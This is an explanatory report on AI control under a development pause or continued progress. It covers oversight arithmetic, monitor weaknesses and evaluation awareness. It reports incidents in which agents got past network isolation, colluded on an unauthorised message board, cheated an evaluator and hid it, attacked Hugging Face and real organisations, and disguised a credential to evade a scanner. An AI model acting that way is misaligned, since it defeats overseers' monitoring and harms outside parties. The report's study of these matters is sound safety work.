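# Keeping advanced AI under human control: during a pause and under continued rapid progress

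## What human control of AI means and what a pause would stop

People who want advanced AI to stay under human control disagree about how fast it should improve. Some would stop development for a time, some would slow it down, and others would let it continue while improving the safeguards alongside it. The debate is about frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability at a given time. Much of it is about whether the people who oversee these models have time to learn how while the models keep changing.

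On 30 November 2026, the heads of two leading AI developers asked for limits on progress, but neither company asked for a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed laws to slow development but called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He did want the US government to have the power to order a temporary halt, The Business Times (2026) reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. Hours after Amodei's proposal, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published an essay asking for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The essay also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (OpenAI, 2026).

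### Control and alignment

People control an AI system when they can see what it is doing, stop it, correct it, and decide whether anyone builds its successor. The first three abilities resemble the control loop engineers use for other machines. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides that loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and adds that whoever is in control must also be able to set goals and change them later. Deciding about successors is part of setting and changing goals. A company could monitor each of its models without error and still lose control of the direction of their development if it let the models choose their successors.

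Putting a human reviewer in the process does not secure any of this. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that real oversight requires a reviewer who has good enough information, has enough time to judge it, is allowed to step in, and can change what happens next. Without these conditions, approval becomes largely a formality. Chin and colleagues set a related requirement, which they call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics. The controller needs enough capacity, including enough reaction time, to deal with whatever gets in the way. Reaction time while a system is running is different from the pace at which developers build new systems, but a quicker succession of models also leaves reviewers less time to learn how each one behaves.

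Humans can lose control of AI to varying degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss-of-control events from open sources, also cites a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, under which the operator can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. The institute grades its warnings from 0 to 5. At the mild end, a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event.

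Chin and colleagues define control even more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. One of their examples is a court system swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Systems already in use cause losses of this kind, and stopping new models would not undo them. The dispute about pausing mostly concerns the narrower sense, control over the AI systems themselves.

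Alignment is the degree to which a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. It is a property of the system, whereas control is an ability that people have, and either can exist without the other. Suppose a model would copy a company's customer records to an outside server if it got the chance, but its operators give it read-only access to a single database and no internet connection, log what it does, and can switch it off. That model is misaligned but, for the moment, under control. Now suppose a different system runs a region's electricity grid exactly as its operators want, but makes thousands of decisions a minute that no engineer can follow, and nobody can switch it off without blacking out the region. That system is aligned, but its operators have lost most of their control over it. OpenAI has warned about this second kind of case, saying that even perfectly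 aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

The first arrangement lasts only as long as the restrictions hold, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system with few permissions can still do harm if its outputs influence people or pass to systems with broader permissions. The second depends entirely on the alignment being right, and nobody can check that it is. Chin and colleagues count sufficient alignment as one of four requirements for control, along with setting goals, a working control loop and requisite variety. That weighting seems fair, since alignment makes control easier and restrictions can partly substitute for it.

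### How developers build and use a frontier model

A pause stops some part of AI development, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in stages. In pretraining, developers train a model for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns to predict such data and gains broad knowledge in the process. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good outputs and penalising bad ones. They rely on human judgements or on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. They alternate this training with evaluation until the model meets their specifications, then connect it to tools and other software and put it to use. In internal use, the company's own staff work with the model, often to build the next one. Release makes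 it available to customers or the public, and developers continue to monitor and update it afterwards.

Until about the start of 2025, most gains in AI capability came from larger pretraining runs. Since then, they have come increasingly from later training and from giving models more computing power while they work on a task. A pause that covered only pretraining would therefore still allow the methods behind much of the recent progress. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, so that anyone can download and run the models, and a later pause could not recall them.

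### Five policies on speed

Under full-speed development, companies run every stage as fast as money, chips and competition allow, and work on safeguards at the same time. They may do a great deal of safety work, but no rule requires them to finish it before starting the next stage.

Pacing lets capabilities advance only as fast as people can build and check the safeguards. In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The AI Futures Project, a group that has published proposals for slowing AI development, defines pacing more broadly in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability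 level. A stop of several years could count as pacing under that definition but not under Amodei's. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, though it is unclear from their signatures which definition they had in mind.

Under a conditional pause, a developer continues its work until tests show that a model has crossed some threshold of capability or risk. It then stops work on more capable models until it can show that its safeguards are good enough. This is a kind of if-then commitment, the usual form of the safety frameworks that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated in 2025. The weakness is that a test needs a model to run on, so the pause can start only after at least part of the training that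 made the model dangerous. The pause can still prevent further training, wider internal use and release.

A temporary pause starts by decision or on a set date, regardless of the latest test results, and ends on a set date or when certain work is complete. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argued for one in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the day after Amodei's second essay. He proposed pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

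Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, reported widespread agreement that a moratorium would not withdraw current systems, ban academic research on them or stop safety research, provided the research did not involve building dangerous systems. A pause usually targets the training of new frontier models, but companies can pause other work too. In September 2026, OpenAI paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models.

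The best-known request for a temporary pause is an open letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No such pause followed. Later that year, Manheim wrote that a voluntary six-month stop was more of a distraction than a serious proposal, but that it had begun to shift what people were willing to discuss. In 2026, Amodei objected that the models of 2023 had been too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones, though he thinks an extra year or two would be well spent now.

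An indefinite halt has no end date, but it may or may not be permanent. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams (2026) reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Manheim's proposed moratorium would have no fixed end for any dangerous type of model, but experts could relax it once they agreed that a given type was safe. Most halts also set a ceiling and allow development below it.

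The table gives the typical form of each policy. Individual proposals depart from it.

| Policy | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | Evaluation | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed development | Continue | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Pacing | Continue, with delays | Continues, and decides when the next step may start | New models may have to wait | New models may have to wait |
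| Conditional pause | Stop once a model crosses the threshold | Continues | Restricted for that model | Stops for that model |
| Temporary pause | Stop for new frontier models | Usually continues | Existing models only | Existing models stay available |
| Indefinite halt | Stop above a ceiling, with no end date | Continues below the ceiling | Continues below the ceiling | Continues below the ceiling |

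### The gap between capability and control

All five policies act on the relation between what AI systems can do and what people can do to govern them. Sienicki and Sienicki write it as a subtraction:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The capability-control gap, G(t), is C_AI(t) minus C_control(t). C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. The gap widens whenever AI capabilities grow faster than the capacity to control them.

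In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei worried about a later swarm with greater capabilities and a similar level of misalignment. In the notation above, that would be a rise in the first term without enough of a rise in the second.

Some invented numbers show how the policies differ. Let capability start at 10 and control at 6, so that the gap starts at 4.

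| Case | Yearly change in C_AI | Yearly change in C_control | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, control falls behind | +4 | +2 | 8 |
| Full speed, control catches up | +4 | +5 | 2 |
| Pacing | +2 | +2 | 4 |
| Pause, control work continues | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Pause, control work nearly stalls | 0 | +0.5 | 3 |

At full speed both terms move, and the outcome depends on which moves faster. A pause is meant to hold the first term still, so that any progress on control narrows the gap. That term may still move, since methods and chips can improve while training has stopped. The case against pausing rests on the second and last rows. If researchers learn to control AI mainly by studying newer models, or if the models themselves speed up safety work, full speed could leave a smaller gap than a pause in which little gets done. Much of the disagreement is about which rows describe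 the real world. In the pacing row, matching the two rates only preserves whatever gap existed at the start.

The numbers are invented because nobody has real ones, and neither term has an agreed unit. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the most promising basis for capability thresholds, but it would cover only the first term. Sienicki and Sienicki add that putting two unrelated indices on a scale from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable, and that a single control score could hide a failure in one critical place behind improvements elsewhere. They treat the formula as conceptual shorthand, which is the safest way to read it.

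Even with good units for measuring the gap between a model's abilities and human control, we could not judge whether a system is safe just from whether the gap is growing or shrinking. A model might become far better at mathematics while its operators still only let it answer questions on an isolated computer. The gap would have widened, but the safeguards may still be more than adequate. Conversely, if agents with broad access to a company's servers already act faster than anyone can check, the situation remains dangerous even if the gap stays constant, and a pause that produced no work on control would not change that. Control can also weaken while a model's abilities stay the same, for instance when a developer connects the model to new tools before testing the combination.

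Sienicki and Sienicki therefore prefer to ask when a particular deployment's safeguards stop providing adequate evidence, constraints and intervention against a specified harm. They also compare the time between important changes to a system with the time people need to assess a change and respond to it. Control lags when changes come faster than people can assess and respond to them. A developer can deal with the lag by responding faster or by postponing the change until the response is ready.

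## Control while capabilities keep growing

While models keep improving, developers have to establish control again for each new one. They train a model, test it for failures, build safeguards against any they find, check that the safeguards work, deploy the model and start on the next. At full speed these steps overlap, so the next model may finish training while developers are still working out what the current one does wrong.

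More chips and money can shorten training, but testing is harder to speed up. Some failures appear only in long runs, or only when many agents work at once, and a short test of a single agent will miss them. When a test turns up something odd, someone has to recognise it as a failure and find the cause. A new safeguard then needs its own trial, in which people try to defeat it. Much of this work comes late in the cycle, when the company has already spent its money and wants to release, so delays elsewhere tend to shorten the time for checking. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask AI companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. In their view, companies choose to leave too little time for checking because they are racing, and science does not force them to.

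Two reviews of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, give some idea of how long outside checking takes. Anthropic issued a risk report in February 2026, and METR (2026) published its review of the section on AI research about three months later, in May. The review found that section's conclusion inadequately supported, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR then carried out a deeper investigation from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The models it studied included three that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September and the last in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic therefore finished at least one new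 model, and probably two, during METR's 11-week investigation.

### A safeguard that takes a year

Suppose a safeguard takes L months to build and check, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every D months. While people work on the safeguard, task length grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If L is 12 and D is 4, the length of tasks the best models can handle grows eightfold during the work. A team that starts when these models can handle two-hour tasks will finish when they can handle 16-hour tasks. If D is 7, the length grows by a factor of about 3.3, and the same team will finish when the best models can handle tasks of about six and a half hours.

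The safeguard then has to stay in use until its replacement is ready. If the team starts work on the replacement the day it deploys the original, and that work also takes 12 months, the original must cope with models two years more advanced than those available when its design began.

| Doubling time | Growth while the safeguard is built (12 months) | Growth by the time its replacement is ready (24 months) |
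|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 102-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |

The growth depends only on the ratio of L to D. If capabilities double every four months, a team that cuts its work from 12 months to six faces 2.8-fold growth instead of eightfold. If the work still takes 12 months but the doubling time rises to eight months, growth is also 2.8-fold. Building safeguards faster and slowing capability growth therefore have the same effect in this calculation, and much of the debate over pausing is about which is easier to achieve.

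Task length is only a proxy for what makes a safeguard fail. A computer with no network connection stays disconnected however long a task the model on it can do. A monitor that reads an agent's work for signs of trouble is more likely to fail as models improve, because it has to understand the work. The same proportional increase in task length can also add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range it rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so an eightfold increase is a large advance for current models, which are well past 30 minutes.

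### How fast task length is growing

The doubling times come from METR. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks that it gave to both people and AI agents. For each model METR fits a curve of this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner.

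METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The newest figures come from a 20 November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to an account in The Information, cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The four-month doubling time in the example is therefore slightly longer than the latest estimate.

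These readings have become less reliable as the models have improved. To place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and it has been running out of them. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. David Rein of METR wrote: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR warned on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with the tasks it then had. Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the top of the range. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in early 2026, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026).

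The November update adds much longer tasks, which should help. But METR has had to estimate how long people would need for them, and success on tasks that software can check may not carry over to other work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

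Figures from inside companies also look less dramatic. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

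He is right about the level. An agent that finishes fewer than half of its three-hour tasks is far from handling a working week. The growth rate is less clear. A crude fit of METR's type of curve to OpenAI's four figures gives a 50% horizon that rose from around 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The figures may understate the improvement, because researchers may have given the agents harder work as the models got better. If a safeguard takes a year, the horizon would still grow about fivefold in that time at a five-month doubling rate.

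### Checks that weaken as models improve

A safeguard that worked on one model can fail on the next even if nobody has changed the safeguard. This is a particular problem for safeguards that depend on monitorability, which is how reliably overseers can tell what a model is doing from its outputs, reasoning and internal activity. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor.

Many monitors read a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. They work best when a task is too difficult for the model to do without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test of how long a task Astra can do without a chain of thought. The researchers estimate that it succeeds half the time on tasks that most likely take a person 15 to 40 minutes, though the figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Using data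 up to April 2026, they had predicted that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

Astra scored near the top of the researchers' test, so the estimate is rough. Monitors still have a good deal to read, because the longest tasks Astra can do are far longer than any it can do without writing out its reasoning. But half an hour of skilled work is enough to plan something that never appears in the written reasoning, and developers who rely on reading that reasoning have less time to find an alternative than the researchers expected in the spring.

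Tests of a model's behaviour have a related weakness. An alignment test might give a model a chance to cheat and record whether it does. The result means little if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. In a note of 16 November 2026, listed on METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Often the models notice that the surroundings look fake or that the task looks like a trap. They were measuring whether models could recognise such tests, and a model that recognises one may still behave exactly as it would anywhere else. But evaluators cannot tell whether recognising the test has changed the model's behaviour. They can build more realistic tests, but that takes time, and the next model may recognise those too.

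One common response is to have AI systems supervise other AI systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the supervisor is the weaker of the two. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable system, and gave each player an Elo score, the rating used in chess. A player's score in a particular oversight game depends on its general ability. It stays flat while the player is too weak to compete, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the player has mastered the task. In the standard Elo formula, a player who is d points behind wins with probability

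1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

so a deficit of 400 points leaves about a 9% chance.

Engels and colleagues ran four games and calculated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were 400 points behind in general ability. The success rate was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about spotting hidden liars), 10.0% in a game about backdoors in computer code, and 9.4% in a game called Wargames. All four rates fell further when the overseen systems were stronger.

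In nested oversight, a model that has passed inspection inspects a stronger one. Adding layers does not automatically help, because every layer has to succeed. Under the standard Elo formula, an overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, so two such steps both succeed only 6% of the time, which is worse than a single step of 400 points. Extra layers become worthwhile when the overseer has a built-in advantage, for instance if spotting a backdoor is easier than hiding one. With a 300-point bonus at each step, a single step of 400 points succeeds 36% of the time, and two steps of 200 both succeed 41% of the time.

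The study suggests that a fixed overseer becomes less effective as the systems it watches improve. Developers can upgrade the overseer too, but they then have to establish that each new overseer is trustworthy. The results don't measure the chance of keeping control of a real system, because the overseen players were trying to win, which most models are not doing most of the time, and because companies use several safeguards at once. The results also varied between games, which is encouraging because it suggests that the choice of oversight method matters a great deal.

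### What went unnoticed in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came at the end of an episode that began in May. Agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that the company meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's. No human directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this account from a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established.

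*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's separate investigation of the attack, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

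OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built another board within days of the tests restarting.

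After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the working systems of real organisations. That is about one incident per 35,000 transcripts, too rare to find by reading a sample. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the earliest incident dated to April and that Anthropic disclosed the first three on 30 July. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry.

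Many of these models were being tested on their hacking ability, so they had been told to attack something, and Anthropic's incidents involved misconfigured test environments. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence about how the same models behave in an ordinary office than about how quickly companies detect what their models do. Two of the best-funded AI companies, testing their own models, took up to two or three months to learn what those models had done. Both later paused some of their work. At a four-month doubling time, task length grows by about 40% in two months.

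In September Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's guess, given without a calculation. But if he is roughly right, a safeguard that OpenAI began after the July audit and took a year to finish would be ready near the end of that period.

### AI that speeds up AI research

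These calculations all assume a steady doubling time. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, could shorten it. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how this would affect safety work. Each model would arrive sooner than the last and do more of the work on its successor, so people would have less time to verify it before it took on that role.

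Whether the process keeps accelerating by itself depends on how much each model speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose a generation of models takes 12 months to build. If the new model makes research twice as fast and the next generation needs 1.5 times as much research, that generation takes nine months and, at the same rates, the one after it takes just under seven. If research instead becomes 1.5 times as fast and the next generation needs twice as much, that generation takes 16 months, and AI assistance only reduces the slowdown. Cunningham and co-authors estimate that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

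The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its main index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, but with considerable uncertainty, Infobae reported. If the central estimate is right, a safeguard that Anthropic began in October 2025 and finished a year later had to catch up with as much progress as two years would have brought at the old rate.

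In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures.

Anthropic has said it will have specific security and monitoring measures in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR read both the public and private versions of the report and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is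 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Part of the disagreement is about dates and data. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public has not seen. Safety assessments can go out of date quickly. In August the company could plausibly deny that it had crossed the threshold, but by October it appeared to have done so.

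METR's figure comes with serious reservations. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. METR noted that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison years. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unassisted, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

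Other results suggest that people are still doing the hardest parts. METR had six models try to improve on the results of a contest in which volunteers train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 cut the training time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while human contributors need roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1%. Newer models have since overtaken both. OpenAI's specialists said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had come mostly from people, although one of them credited an agent with important suggestions, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR also heard at Anthropic that AI mainly helps researchers and rarely contributes on its own,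 though METR saw signs that this would change.

On this evidence, AI has made AI research considerably faster, at least at one company, but cannot yet do it alone. That may ease concern about a runaway process, but a single lasting doubling of the pace still halves the time available for checking, even if no further doubling follows. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind several times about what the bottlenecks were.

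### The case for continuing

People who favour continuing development at full speed can cite much of the same evidence. Their best argument is that new failures appear only in new models. Nobody could have learned how hundreds of agents organise an attack by studying the chatbots of 2023, and Amodei himself made this objection to the pause proposed that year. The same may be true now, so researchers who spent two years perfecting safeguards for the models of 2026 might find that they had prepared for the wrong failures.

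Safeguards also improve through use. OpenAI's agents exposed weaknesses in its isolation measures that its engineers had overlooked, and the disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI's documented staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and much of that growth came after the July incident. A company that wasn't running its models would not have discovered these weaknesses or felt the same pressure to respond.

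Better models also help with defence. They can find weaknesses in software before attackers do, do some safety research, and supervise other models. In Engels and colleagues' framework, a more capable overseer is more likely to succeed in overseeing any given system, so a developer that stopped improving its overseers while others kept building would fall behind. In early December 2026, the US government and eight large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in code-breaking. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, sees this as a warning that AI will break things nobody expected, and suggests that the consequences would be worse if closed models at American companies were not well ahead. If he is right, defenders were warned because the companies with the most advanced models were willing to warn them.

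The argument about new failures shows only that developers must build new models at some point. How soon they need the next one depends on how much they can still learn from the current ones, and in 2026 they had plenty of new failures to study. OpenAI's engineers had the evidence of their agents' behaviour in May but did not understand it until July. Anthropic's first incident sat in its records for about three months. Amodei himself calls current models an almost endless source of insight.

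Learning through use works when repairs last and the damage from mistakes stays tolerable. OpenAI's first repair to its test systems lasted a few days. The summer's attacks did little damage, but that was partly luck, since nobody had chosen the targets or limited what the agents could do to them. The UN panel likewise concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance about more capable systems. The 77% increase in staff time on safety is a real response, but task length quadruples over those eight months if it doubles every four. Hours of work and task length measure different things, and nobody knows how many hours would have been enough. Still, safety staff would have to grow in number very quickly, or become far more productive, to match that growth.

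The argument from defence is the hardest to settle. OpenAI's agents did best at monitoring training runs, with a success rate of 79%, and handing over that routine work frees people for other things. But designing a good safety test requires judgement about what might go wrong and what would count as evidence of it, and METR's staff found nothing useful in the models' attempts at that sort of work. Reinforcement learning improves models fastest where software can check the answer, so AI may speed up building new models well before it speeds up checking them. Defence can also lag because an AI system may find a weakness in encryption in an afternoon, while replacing that encryption in banks, phones and government networks takes years.

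This imbalance might not last. Models may become good at judging alignment research, and a developer that could show this would have a much stronger case for continuing at full speed. One useful measure would be the time it takes to understand a failure after its first trace appears, which was about two months for OpenAI's agents. If that time fell as quickly as training times with each new model, checking would be keeping up with building, but no company has yet published evidence that it is.

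## Control while capabilities are held still

If AI capabilities stop advancing, the people who oversee AI can keep working on the systems they already have. They still have to find failures and build safeguards, but they don't have to start over with a more capable model every few months. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in 2026, when it withdrew one new model from internal use while it rebuilt the checks on it.

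The model could work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case it disguised a login credential so a scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI's controls judged each action separately, but as its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains, steps that each looked acceptable could together lead to something nobody would have approved.

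OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. Then it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unauthorised actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

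OpenAI assessed its own repair, which covered one model in one setting. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were running in training and evaluation, where OpenAI did not yet monitor every run that used tools.

### Working on the same system

The replay was informative because OpenAI was about to put almost the same model back into use. If a more capable model had replaced it, the old incidents would have been less useful for predicting the new model's behavior.

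Tests also stay useful for longer when models stop changing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a replacement from 20 more recent flaws. A test on which the best model gets full marks cannot show whether the next model is more dangerous, and the answers to the replacement may also end up in later training data. Neither problem gets worse during a pause in training.

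Design changes can also weaken a monitor. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that accounts of a new architecture in Astra had alarmed safety experts, who feared it would make models harder to control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that monitoring a model's written reasoning might get harder, but for reasons unrelated to the architecture. On either view, the difficulty comes with new models.

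Developers could also use a pause to complete their safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a given system or training run is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for this kind of documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but concedes that AI companies cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. During a pause, developers would have only one level to deal with. They could also work through what Rosenbacke and colleagues call review debt, the unresolved findings about one generation of models that a company carries into the next.

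Regulators and users have more catching up to do than developers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature can easily spend half that time on a single law. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei lists time for public deliberation as one benefit of going slower. Slower progress would also help a hospital that spends a year learning where a model makes mistakes, because that knowledge would still apply at the end of the year.

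### A monitor over one year

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor for unauthorised actions. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

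Suppose engineers test this monitor by staging 25 unauthorised actions a month, and it catches all of them. After n successes in n tests, the highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is roughly

3/n

In a year-long pause, the engineers run 300 tests on the same model, so they can rule out a miss rate above about 1%. At full speed, with a new model every four months, they run only 100 tests on each and can rule out only a miss rate above about 3%. This comparison slightly overstates the disadvantage of full speed, because results from one model are some evidence about the next, though nobody knows how much.

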